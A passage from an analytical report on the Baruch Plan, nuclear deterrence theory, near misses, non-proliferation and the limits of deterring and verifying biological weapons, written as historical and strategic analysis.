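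The order of events was a much harder problem. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two advantages in the negotiations were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. If the United States then withdrew, it would still have its bombs and would know much more about potential targets in the Soviet Union.

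The order of steps Gromyko proposed was no fairer, because the United States would have destroyed its arsenal before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not secretly building one. Historians believe that the Soviet government made the proposal mainly for propaganda and did not expect the United States to accept it.

In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Other governments took the abstentions as an effective veto. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for Congress, follows the talks for another three years. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate, and the talks stopped in November 1949, after the Soviet test.

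### Wide but weak support

Remarkably, the United States government officially proposed to give up its monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the proposal to the shock of Hiroshima, the recent experience of a terrible war, widespread enthusiasm for new international institutions, and the prestige of the atomic scientists. But they find that much of the support was shallow, because people backed international control for very different reasons.

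Byrnes set up Acheson's committee partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and away from Congress. Other officials wanted credit for negotiating and expected to blame the Soviet Union when the talks failed. Baruch and his team preferred having no agreement to making further concessions, because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades without a deal. Truman was interested at first, but the discovery of Soviet spies and a series of disputes with Moscow changed his mind. By mid-1946, around the time Baruch presented the plan, the American government was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

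Many scientists spent much of 1946 on a domestic fight over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American atomic programme, which left them less time for the international plan. Even the plan's committed supporters gave up, and by the middle of 1947 Oppenheimer himself was urging Baruch's successor to withdraw from the talks.

### Who or what was to blame

One explanation is that Baruch was to blame. Summerscales writes that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report but immediately rejected Baruch's plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Oppenheimer called that plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". He accepted that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential part of the explanation, but he criticised his own government for relying on UN committees instead of approaching Soviet leaders directly. Wu similarly thinks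 the Americans relied too much on a technical scheme and gave too little thought to what the Soviet Union needed.

Another explanation is that Stalin would have refused any plan. After August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the project.

A third possibility is that no plan could have satisfied both governments. American officials wanted inspectors who could find a hidden bomb factory anywhere in the Soviet Union, but such inspectors would also have given the American air force a list of targets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman see this conflict between openness and security as a general obstacle to arms control. The conflict was especially severe in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb and some of its generals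 wanted to attack.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that any of several causes would have been enough to make the plan fail. They doubt that better policymaking would have saved it without a much larger change, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or far less conflict over Europe. This seems right, although historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Baruch's changes made the plan easier to refuse. The United States never offered the original version, so we cannot be sure that Stalin would have refused it, but even that version would have let the United States keep its bombs until the end of the transition.

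The preventive-war argument also made agreement harder. Every public suggestion that the United States should bomb Soviet atomic plants gave Moscow another reason to hide them. The diplomat George Kennan warned in 1947 that threats could make it too damaging for the Soviet government to yield, even when yielding was the sensible choice.

### Whether nuclear superiority helps states coerce others

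The monopoly seems to have given Washington little bargaining power, though perhaps Washington failed to press its advantage. Byrnes had hoped in 1945 that the bomb would strengthen his position in negotiations over the post-war settlement, but he found that it did not help and turned to international control that winter. Wu notes that the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia and the Soviet blockade of Berlin both took place during the monopoly, and concludes that the bomb was too powerful to be useful in such disputes. The bomb may still have deterred an invasion of western Europe, but we do not know whether Stalin would otherwise have ordered one.

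Political scientists have looked for a more general answer in later crises. Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), analysed 52 pairings of states from 20 crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to get its way. He argues that such crises are contests in risk-taking, and that the state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more risks.

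Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013). They studied more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour and backed the demand with a military threat. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states, even after they adjusted for the fact that governments choose which threats to make. They argue that threats work best when the state making them could seize what it wants anyway, or could carry out the threat with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing anything, and a government that used them to enforce a demand would face serious consequences.

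Both findings could be correct, because they concern different questions. Having more warheads than a nuclear-armed opponent may help a state in a crisis, while having nuclear weapons at all may do little to make its ordinary demands succeed. Kroenig's 20 crises are also a small sample in which the same few countries keep appearing.

Sechser and Fuhrmann's work is closer to the situation of the 1940s because it includes demands by nuclear states on states without nuclear weapons, which Kroenig's cases exclude by definition. But neither study is much help in judging an ultimatum like Russell's. Few governments have ever demanded that a great power open its territory to inspectors and give up a whole class of weapons, and a target will suffer more before giving in to a larger demand.

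### A weapon that could disarm its rivals

The American monopoly was hard to turn into control mainly because the bomb could not disarm the Soviet Union. American planners could not find the Soviet atomic programme and had no way to counter the Soviet army. A monopoly holder that could quickly destroy its rivals' weapons, armies and laboratories, with few deaths on any side, would not face these obstacles. Its threats would be much easier to believe because it could carry them out without serious consequences for itself. Sechser and Fuhrmann's findings would then be a poor guide, since their explanation depends on nuclear weapons being bad at seizing things and on their use having serious consequences for the user.

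The American monopoly ended after four years because the United States had no way to stop Soviet scientists from working. A state that could keep destroying its rivals' programmes would keep its monopoly much longer, although it would have to keep finding them.

Other obstacles would remain. The holder would have to know how strong it was, and in 1946 even the president did not know how many bombs the United States had. It would also have to be willing to attack countries that had not attacked it. After winning, it would have to govern or inspect those countries for as long as the danger lasted. That would take people and local cooperation as well as weapons.

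A voluntary agreement would probably be even harder to reach than in 1946. A rival that let inspectors in would expose everything it had to a state that could destroy it at will, with little reason to trust that state to give up its weapon at the end of the process.

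## Several holders: nuclear deterrence and limits on proliferation

Since the Soviet test of August 1949, at least two rival states have had nuclear weapons with no authority above them, and nobody has used one in war. This period is the strongest historical candidate for a lasting alternative to both central control and catastrophe. We need to explain why states with nuclear weapons have not used them against each other and why so few states have them.

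### Why an easy attack can still be a bad idea

A single nuclear weapon that gets through can destroy a city, so attack is easy and a good enough defence is nearly impossible. Oppenheimer concluded that the atomic bomb was a weapon for aggressors. The American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, replied that this was true only if the attacker did not have to fear retaliation. A government gains little by destroying its enemy's cities a few hours before it loses its own. Retaliation need not be certain, because a good chance of it is enough to make victory not worth the risk.

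Brodie was impatient with people who demanded world government "or else" without asking whether it was feasible. He also saw a danger in abolishing the bomb by agreement, because a state that secretly kept some bombs would have a monopoly, which he thought would be one of the most disastrous situations imaginable. A ban would therefore have to be almost 100 per cent effective. In a world with several large arsenals, a few hidden bombs would make much less difference.

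But an attacker may aim at the other side's weapons instead of its cities, and so prevent retaliation. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) compared this problem to an armed householder meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Suppose two states, A and B, each choose whether to strike or wait, and neither can retaliate effectively after a surprise attack. The table uses Schelling's pay-offs, multiplied by ten. A's pay-off comes first in each cell.

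| | B waits | B strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | −5, 5 |
| **A strikes** | 5, −5 | 0, 0 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too, because 10 is better than 5. But if A is sure that B will strike, A should strike, because 0 is better than −5. If A thinks that B will strike with probability q, its expected pay-offs are:

- Waiting: 10(1 − q) − 5q
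- Striking: 5(1 − q)

Waiting is better only if q is below 50 per cent. Above that, A attacks even though it would much rather have peace.

Now suppose both states have missile submarines that would survive any attack. The state that strikes first destroys some of the other's weapons but still loses its own cities. These pay-offs are made up for illustration.

| | B waits | B strikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
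| **A waits** | 10, 10 | −10, −8 |
| **A strikes** | −8, −10 | −9, −9 |

Striking first still reduces the damage slightly if war is coming anyway. But it is now the better choice only if A is at least about 95 per cent sure that B will strike. Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this kind of threshold the "critical risk". If striking first did not reduce the damage at all, the critical risk would be 100 per cent.

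Secure retaliation also discourages a first strike when peace becomes less attractive. Suppose A is about to lose an important ally, so peace is now worth only 4 to it. In the first table, A should strike even if it is certain that B will wait, because striking is then worth 5. In the second table, A should still wait unless it is about 92 per cent sure that B will attack.

Schelling asked whether two sides' small fears of attack could reinforce each other until one side attacked. In his model, the fears do not grow gradually. Both sides choose to wait if each has a 20 per cent chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, but both choose to strike if each has an 80 per cent chance. Both also strike if only one has an 80 per cent chance, because the other attacks in self-defence and the first expects this.

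Deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, so 200 safe bombers may deter as well as 2,000 with a 10 per cent chance of survival. Schelling thought that a treaty limiting missiles might be more stable if it allowed more of them. Suppose a state needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each attacking missile has a 50 per cent chance of destroying one of them. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker needs just over 200 missiles if the defender starts with 200, but more than 2,400 if the defender starts with 800.

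More weapons can also make a first strike more tempting. Ellsberg considered a proposal to put unprotected American missiles at fixed sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily destroy them in a surprise attack, so they would do little to deter one. But they would do a lot of damage if the United States fired first. This would give the Soviet Union more to fear from waiting and the United States more to gain from striking, so both critical risks would fall.

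### What deterrence requires

Mutual deterrence works well only under certain conditions, and most of them fail when the possible attacker is a small group.

| Condition | Why it matters | Whether it holds for small groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are few holders | Each can watch the others, and there are few pairs of enemies | No, if the weapon is easy to make |
| Victims know who attacked | They cannot retaliate against an unknown enemy | Often not |
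| Retaliatory forces survive | Otherwise the attacker can escape punishment | Yes, but the group may have no territory or cities to retaliate against |
| Leaders can be deterred and control their weapons | They must care about the losses and be able to stop their own side from attacking | Not if the members are willing to die |

Brodie thought it inconceivable that a country could suffer an atomic attack without knowing who was responsible, because there were only two or three great powers and an attack would follow a long period of obvious hostility. The attacker's identity becomes less certain as more states get nuclear weapons. Schelling mentions that a third state might provoke a war between two others through an attack that they blamed on each other.

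The success of nuclear deterrence is therefore weak evidence about a weapon that is decisive in anyone's hands, especially a pathogen that an attacker could release in secret.

Secure second-strike capability does not fully explain the nuclear peace. According to Bostrom, nuclear strategists widely believe that both superpowers had a reasonably secure one by the mid-1960s. Before that, American war planners were much more inclined towards a pre-emptive strike in a crisis, yet the Berlin and Cuban crises of those years passed without nuclear war. Perhaps Brodie was right that a good chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. Neither government may have wanted a war badly enough for the security of the other's second strike to matter, or they may have been lucky.

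### Whether more nuclear states would be safer

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful, because they make governments cautious. He pointed out that Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War because they expected an easy victory, but Kennedy and Khrushchev were very careful in the Cuban missile crisis because they could have lost everything.

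Waltz also thought that nuclear weapons removed some of the usual reasons for war. A state that can retaliate does not need to conquer its neighbours' land as a buffer. It also has less need to worry about falling behind, because its missiles do not have to defeat other missiles, and an old one can still destroy a city. He found it odd that people expected new nuclear states to do to each other what the existing ones had never done.

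Waltz attributed the post-war peace both to nuclear weapons and to there being only two great powers, each of which knew exactly whom to watch. This makes it harder to tell how much nuclear weapons contributed. The second explanation is also less reassuring now that China is a third major nuclear power.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in their later book *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, thought that more nuclear states would make the world less stable. He worried that the organisations in charge of the weapons would not behave as carefully as Waltz's theory requires. For example, an air force might keep its bombers at a few convenient bases where an enemy could easily destroy them, even though dispersing them would make the country safer. *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, calls the debate an unfair fight because Waltz has to be right every time and Sagan only once.

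That comment is fair if the aim is to avoid nuclear war altogether, but it doesn't settle whether the spread of nuclear weapons saves lives on average. Suppose the weapons reduce the chance of a conventional war between two countries from 50 per cent to 10 per cent, and the war would kill a million people. They then save 400,000 lives on average. If they also create a 1 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills 40 million people, they cause 400,000 deaths on average. Nobody knows the real probabilities well enough to be confident which effect is larger.

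Waltz and his critics also disagree about what would happen if deterrence failed. According to *Waltzing to Armageddon?*, a critical review in The National Interest, Waltz expected that a few well-chosen nuclear strikes would probably make both sides back down quickly. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution 30 Years Later*, a discussion of a book by Jervis, one contributor describes how a limited strike could instead lead to a much bigger war. The victim might mistake it for the start of an all-out attack and fire its own weapons before it lost them.

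### Near misses

Several incidents suggest that Sagan's concern is realistic.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Their crews did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to later accounts by people on board, the submarine's captain was out of contact with Moscow, thought war might have begun, and wanted to get the torpedo ready. Another senior officer, Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him. The accounts differ about how close the captain came to firing.

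On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Somebody had accidentally fed a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off, but officers checked the satellites and radars, found nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that five American missiles were approaching. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with more missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

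The two false alarms partly support the theory of deterrence. Schelling pointed out that a state whose forces can survive an attack can wait to find out whether a warning is real. But secure retaliation would not have helped much on B-59, where the danger was that a frightened officer might act without orders.

Schelling did not think governments could remove this kind of danger, because what a government does in a crisis depends on who is in the room, which studies they have finished, and what junior officers decide for themselves. He argued that this uncertainty is also part of what deters. Nobody would believe a threat to commit national suicide over a small neutral country, but sending troops there creates a real risk that events will get out of control, which the enemy has to take seriously. States that use nuclear weapons to deter smaller attacks therefore rely partly on the possibility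 of an accident.

### How much the record can tell us

Bostrom notes that scholars still dispute how close the Cold War came to nuclear war, and that some think it took much luck to avoid one. The near misses cannot settle this by themselves, because a long list of false alarms could mean that the safeguards were failing repeatedly or that they worked every time. If ten incidents each had a one in ten chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all ten was 35 per cent, but if each had a one in a thousand chance, it was 99 per cent.

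The 77 years from the first Soviet test to late 2026 passed without a nuclear war. We can also ask how surprising this would be at different levels of annual risk. For the table, we assume that the risk has been constant and will stay the same.

| Annual risk of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one | Chance of one in the next century |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
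| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

The record of peace is strong evidence against a 5 per cent annual risk of war, because at that rate the chance of avoiding war until now would have been only 2 per cent. But it barely distinguishes between annual risks of 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent, since peace until now is only about twice as likely at the lower figure. That difference in risk matters a great deal over the next century.

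The risk has probably varied a lot from year to year. The year of the Cuban missile crisis was more dangerous than most, so counting years gives a false sense of precision. The risk of a catastrophe, in the sense used here, is also lower than the risk of nuclear war, because a war might end after a few explosions.

Survivorship bias is not a good reason to ignore the record's evidence about nuclear wars that would kill 15 per cent of the world's people, because billions would survive to study it. The record might be biased about wars that would kill everyone, since nobody would be left to study it after one.

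*Beyond Waltz's Nuclear World* objects to relying on deterrence for a different reason. It argues that fear of destruction cannot be a permanent basis for order, and that nuclear states need to build trust. If they succeeded, the annual risk of nuclear war could fall over time, as it would have to for the arrangement to last indefinitely.

### Why there are only nine nuclear states

Nine countries have nuclear weapons as of 2026, far fewer than many people expected. According to *Atomic Age*, an early article in Time, James Chadwick, Britain's leading adviser on the bomb, thought that a country with the necessary materials could build one within five years even without American help. In March 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. Waltz counted seven in 1981, including India and Israel, and expected there someday to be ten, twelve or eighteen.

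Chadwick may have been roughly right about what countries could do, since the Soviet Union took four years, but he did not forecast how many would try. Kennedy warned about what might happen if efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons failed. Governments then put much more effort into preventing it.

The main result was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons but keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Nearly every country has joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

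Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check that they are not diverting nuclear material. Each country declares how much material it has and where it is kept. Inspectors measure it, put seals on containers, install cameras, and compare what they find with what the country declared. They aim to notice missing material before anyone can turn it into a bomb.

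Much like the scheme that Oppenheimer and his colleagues rejected in 1946, this arrangement lets states keep their own enrichment plants if they promise not to misuse them. It has worked better than Oppenheimer's group expected, but the group correctly predicted its weaknesses. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret weapons programme, partly at sites it had never declared. The IAEA then created the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in countries that accept it. A state can also build up its nuclear industry legally and then leave the treaty with three months' notice.

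Other measures made the treaty more effective. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology formed a group to coordinate restrictions on their sales. The United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, so they had less need for their own bombs. It also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons programmes. South Africa dismantled the six bombs it had built, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

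Some governments have used force to limit proliferation. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear sites twice since June 2025, and Iran's most highly enriched uranium is no longer under safeguards. Before the attacks, Iran had enough of this material, if enriched further, for nine bombs by the IAEA's usual yardstick of about 42 kilograms per bomb.

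Attacking nuclear sites can therefore delay a programme while making it harder to know what is left. It may also give other governments a reason to want nuclear weapons. North Korea left the treaty, built an arsenal, and has not suffered a similar attack. Other governments may conclude that its nuclear weapons are the reason, although its ability to do terrible damage to South Korea with conventional artillery could also explain it.

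It is hard to say how much each measure did to limit proliferation, because many countries probably never wanted nuclear weapons. All the measures depended on bombs needing fissile material, which is hard to make. If bombs could be made from glass, metal and a battery, inspectors could not control the ingredients in the same way.

### Control by a group

A few powerful states keep their own nuclear weapons and use treaties, export restrictions, alliances, sanctions and sometimes bombing raids to stop others from getting them. A supporter of central control could reasonably argue that the world survived because there was a good deal of control over who had nuclear weapons.

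But this is not central control as this report uses the term. Four states outside the treaty have nuclear weapons. More importantly, nobody can order the United States, Russia or China to disarm, or stop them from using the weapons they have. The group limits how many states can start a nuclear war, and deterrence discourages those states from starting one.

The nuclear record therefore counts against the claim that a world of independent states must quickly destroy itself once several of them have a decisive weapon. It does not show that such a world would be safe without limits on access, because nuclear weapons have never been available without them. It also cannot show that the present arrangement will last, and the technology it depends on is changing.

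### Threats to secure retaliation

Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons to disarm it. States have usually protected their weapons against this by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them on submarines and mobile launchers. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that more accurate weapons have made hardening less reliable and better sensors have made hiding less reliable. They think this helps explain why nuclear states still compete so hard, since a state must work to secure its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack and can later lose it.

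Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas responded critically to Lieber and Press in the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2018). A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect, which is one reason to doubt that it is practical. The table shows the chance of destroying every weapon in an arsenal if each attack on a weapon succeeds or fails independently.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | All of 20 weapons | All of 100 weapons |
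| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon would probably still miss at least one out of 100. It could not test the whole plan beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or move its launchers unexpectedly. However, the strikes might not succeed or fail independently of each other. A new method of finding submarines, for example, could reveal a whole fleet at once. Small arsenals are also much more vulnerable than large ones.

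Even if a disarming strike is impractical, a government that fears one may build more weapons or prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack. Preparing to fire on warning leaves less time to recognise a false alarm like the one in 1983. Lieber and Press conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. By Ellsberg's reasoning, that policy could make US rivals more willing to strike first in a crisis, because they would have more to lose by waiting.

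*The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) adds that most analysts underestimate how hard it will be to keep a state from using its nuclear weapons once it is fighting a conventional war. This is plausible if the losing side would otherwise face a disastrous defeat, since it could then have very little to gain by waiting.

Missile defence could weaken retaliation even if it could not stop a full attack. Suppose a country can shoot down 50 warheads and its rival has 300. If the rival fires first, 250 get through. But if the country strikes first and destroys 85 per cent of the rival's warheads, only 45 are left, and the defence might stop them all. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a missile shield, later called Golden Dome, to protect the United States against major powers as well as smaller ones. Russia and China have to plan for the possibility that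 the shield will work this well, so it could worry them even if it does not.

The treaties that limited this competition have ended. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries with no binding limits on their arsenals.

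President Putin offered to keep observing the limits, but Trump declined and wants a new agreement that includes China, which has refused to join one. China has far fewer warheads than Russia or the United States, although *No limits, no inspections* (Fox News, 2026) reports a projection that it will have about 1,000 by 2030.

In *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press use the term "nuclear tripolarity" for a world with three leading nuclear powers instead of two. A third power makes a stable agreement harder if each country wants as many weapons as its two rivals combined, because they cannot all have that at once. But all three can have a secure ability to retaliate, because that depends on how many of a country's weapons would survive an attack.

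Meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the leaders of the three countries repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), points out that a similar dialogue among five nuclear powers has produced no tangible results on arms control since 2010. He proposes that they freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate, but negotiations had not begun by December.

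## Biological weapons: the attacker's advantage and the number of possible attackers

The conditions that make nuclear deterrence work are much harder to meet for biological weapons. Whether biological weapons are decisive depends on how well defences work, how many people could cause a catastrophe, and how many of those people would want to.

### Why attacking is cheaper than defending

Koblentz argued in 2003 that the offence-defence balance in biological warfare strongly favours the attacker. He used Glaser and Kaufmann's cost ratio but counted an attack as successful if it caused casualties, whether or not the attacker gained territory. He based his conclusion on the weapons' potency and variety, the ease of surprise and the difficulty of defence.

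Koblentz cited a 1969 United Nations study on the potency of biological weapons. It put the cost of causing one civilian casualty per square kilometre at about $2,000 with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with chemical weapons and $1 with biological weapons. He warned that nobody knows how these figures were calculated, so they deserve little weight.

The variety of possible pathogens is a problem for the defender because most vaccines and tests work against only one disease. The open literature describes some thirty pathogens as suitable for causing mass casualties, and most state programmes have worked on ten to fifteen. Even so, some of the pathogens that Iraq and the Soviet Union chose surprised American experts. Defensive programmes therefore tend to lag behind offensive ones.

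Biological weapons can easily achieve surprise, but Koblentz also called their reliance on it an Achilles' heel, because a government that learns what its enemy has prepared can stock the right medicines and warn its hospitals, which could greatly reduce the harm. The secret may also come out all at once, as it did when the head of Iraq's weapons programmes defected to Jordan in 1995.

Defence is difficult mainly because it has to be ready beforehand. In 2003 there were licensed vaccines against only two of the most dangerous agents, and no detector could recognise an attack as it happened. A mask protects only somebody already wearing it. Defenders have some time to respond because people usually fall ill several days after infection. Antibiotics given in that period can help against most bacteria, but in 2003 there were few effective treatments for viruses.

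Koblentz estimated that a new vaccine took eight to ten years and $300–400 million to develop, whereas turning a pathogen into a weapon took two to three years. At that price, one vaccine cost between one and a half and four times as much as Iraq's entire biological programme. The United States had spent more than $250 million over six years vaccinating its forces against anthrax, but only 83,000 of its 2.4 million service members had completed the course.

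These comparisons are, as he said, "somewhat crude". They compare the cost of developing a product with the cost of running a programme, and a vaccine can protect people for decades. They are also out of date, since companies developed COVID-19 vaccines in under a year. But they show that the attacker had a large advantage in 2003.

It is less clear that this advantage is worth much to a government. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, argue that biological weapons have shown little military value, because states have hardly ever used them. Only Japan has used them on a large scale, in China during the Second World War. Pilch and Pomper (2020), in *Asia-Pacific Perspective on Biological Weapons and Nuclear Deterrence in the Pandemic Era*, write that this may have killed several hundred thousand people. But in one attack in 1941 the disease apparently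 spread to Japan's own troops, making nearly 10,000 ill and killing 1,700.

Koblentz thinks biological weapons could be useful to an army, for example against ports and supply depots far from its own soldiers. The disagreement over their military usefulness matters a lot for predicting what generals will do, but much less for an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible, because casualties are the right measure of that attacker's success.

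### Whether biological weapons can deter

The political scientist Susan Martin argued in 2002 that the spread of biological weapons might make states more cautious, if the weapons deterred attacks as well as nuclear weapons do. She expected them to let even small states protect their vital interests and keep great powers from intervening. Because biological weapons are easier to get than nuclear ones, she thought they would eventually change international politics even more than nuclear weapons had.

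Martin accepted that the effects of a biological attack are harder to predict, but she thought the possible destruction was great enough to make up for this. She used the strategist Glenn Snyder's formula, which Howard (2016) reproduces. To see whether a threat will deter, we multiply the damage from retaliation by the probability that it happens, and compare the result with what the attacker expects to gain. If retaliation would kill a million people but has only a 10 per cent chance of working, the attacker should still expect to lose 100,000 people, which is far too many for most of the things that governments fight over.

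Koblentz replied that biological weapons cannot give a state an assured ability to retaliate. A state planning a surprise attack can wait for the right weather and target, but a retaliating state may not be able to. Nobody has much experience of using these weapons, and testing them realistically would require experimenting on people. Defences make the result of an attack even less certain.

He also argued that the need for secrecy weakens biological weapons as a deterrent. They cannot deter an attacker who does not know about them, but if the defender announces what it has, the attacker can vaccinate its people and stock medicines. If this cuts the possible deaths in the example from a million to 50,000, the average loss falls to 5,000. Nuclear weapons do not have this problem, because knowing about them does not make a city's residents any safer.

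Koblentz gave two examples of threats that failed because they were secret. North Korea behaved aggressively in the late 1960s, reportedly because it believed its new chemical and biological weapons would prevent a strong American response. The United States did not know about the weapons and responded forcefully. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq kept a reserve of missiles with chemical and biological warheads, which their commanders had permission to fire if a nuclear weapon hit Baghdad. Israel and the United States did not find out about this until 1995.

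These cases show that a secret arsenal deters nobody, but they don't show that an openly announced one would fail. Cross and Carus know of only two countries, Egypt and the United States, that admitted to having biological weapons while their programmes were active. They point out that Britain, France and the United States gave up their biological weapons and relied on nuclear ones for deterrence. This suggests that biological weapons were the worse deterrent, although a state without nuclear weapons might have kept its biological ones.

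The idea came up again in 2015, when Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, suggested that non-contagious biological weapons might help countries manage with much smaller nuclear arsenals, reducing the danger of a nuclear winter. In *On winter-safe deterrence and biological weapons*, he reports that Koblentz and two other specialists rejected the suggestion because the weapons' effects are too unpredictable.

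Koblentz's argument is stronger than Martin's. Martin is right that a small chance of enormous losses can deter a government, but an attacker can do a lot to reduce those losses once warned. Koblentz accepts that biological weapons might deter an enemy from using the same kind of weapon, or add a little to a state's overall ability to deter, but this is much less security than a fleet of missile submarines provides.

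### Anonymous attacks

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the nerve gas attack in Tokyo, released biological agents a dozen times in the early 1990s. Koblentz notes that nobody knew of these attacks until the trial of the cult's leaders years later. The attacks failed, so there were no patients to investigate. Even when there are patients, investigators may not know whom to suspect. The FBI, for example, took years to name a suspect for the anthrax letters of 2001.

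Koblentz also worried that someone might use an anonymous biological attack to start a war between others. A state or terrorist group in the Middle East could infect American troops there and leave evidence that pointed to another country. The superpowers could at least track where a missile had come from.

A government that cannot rely on deterrence may decide to attack first. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan because officials believed it had helped al-Qaeda to develop chemical weapons. Some in the administration doubted the evidence and the legal case. The national security adviser, Sandy Berger, asked what they would say if they left the factory alone and somebody then released nerve gas in the New York subway, but that argument could justify bombing almost any suspicious laboratory.

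Denial, which means making attacks achieve less, could still deter an anonymous attacker. The European Leadership Network's *Deterrence without destruction* suggests that early warning of outbreaks and good preparation might discourage attacks in this way, though they would not deter someone who thinks the preparations will fail.

### Why nobody verifies the ban

States tried for years to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft protocol. American officials said the inspections would not be thorough enough to find a secret weapons programme and could expose companies' commercial secrets and classified defence work.

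Both complaints could be true, although they sound contradictory. The equipment is dual-use, and modern methods make large dedicated factories and permanent stockpiles unnecessary, so there may be no conclusive evidence to find. Inspectors would have to look closely at many innocent laboratories. Honest companies and governments would insist on a right to refuse inspections, and cheats could use that right too.

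Even genuinely defensive research can look suspicious. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that American agencies had built a small plant capable of producing biological agents and had tested bomblets of a Soviet design. The agencies said these projects were for defence and therefore legal. The United States had not included some of the work in its yearly declarations to the United Nations.

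Supporters of inspections accept that inspections would often miss violations, but argue that even a small chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, because exposure would harm a government much more than cheating could benefit it. If the benefit of cheating is 10 and the harm from exposure is 100, any chance of detection above 10 per cent should deter the government. If the benefit is 50, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. Koblentz thinks a state that badly wants to change its position in the world will value the weapons highly, so weak inspections would mainly deter the states that were least interested in them.

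Cross and Carus reach a similar conclusion about detection. They use Tristan Volpe's term "dead zone" for technologies that are both widespread in civilian life and hard to tell apart from weapons. For such technologies, verification would have to be very intrusive and might still miss violations.

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan avoided this problem by giving one authority all the dangerous nuclear plants. Nobody could do the same for biology without taking over a large part of medicine, brewing and university research.

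### Many states could, but few have tried

In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment estimated that more than 100 states were capable of developing biological weapons. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen that have had organised programmes since the start of the twentieth century, and never more than ten at once. Most of these programmes had fewer than 100 staff and never produced an effective weapon. Only the Soviet Union and the United States are known to have become able to spread biological agents on a large scale.

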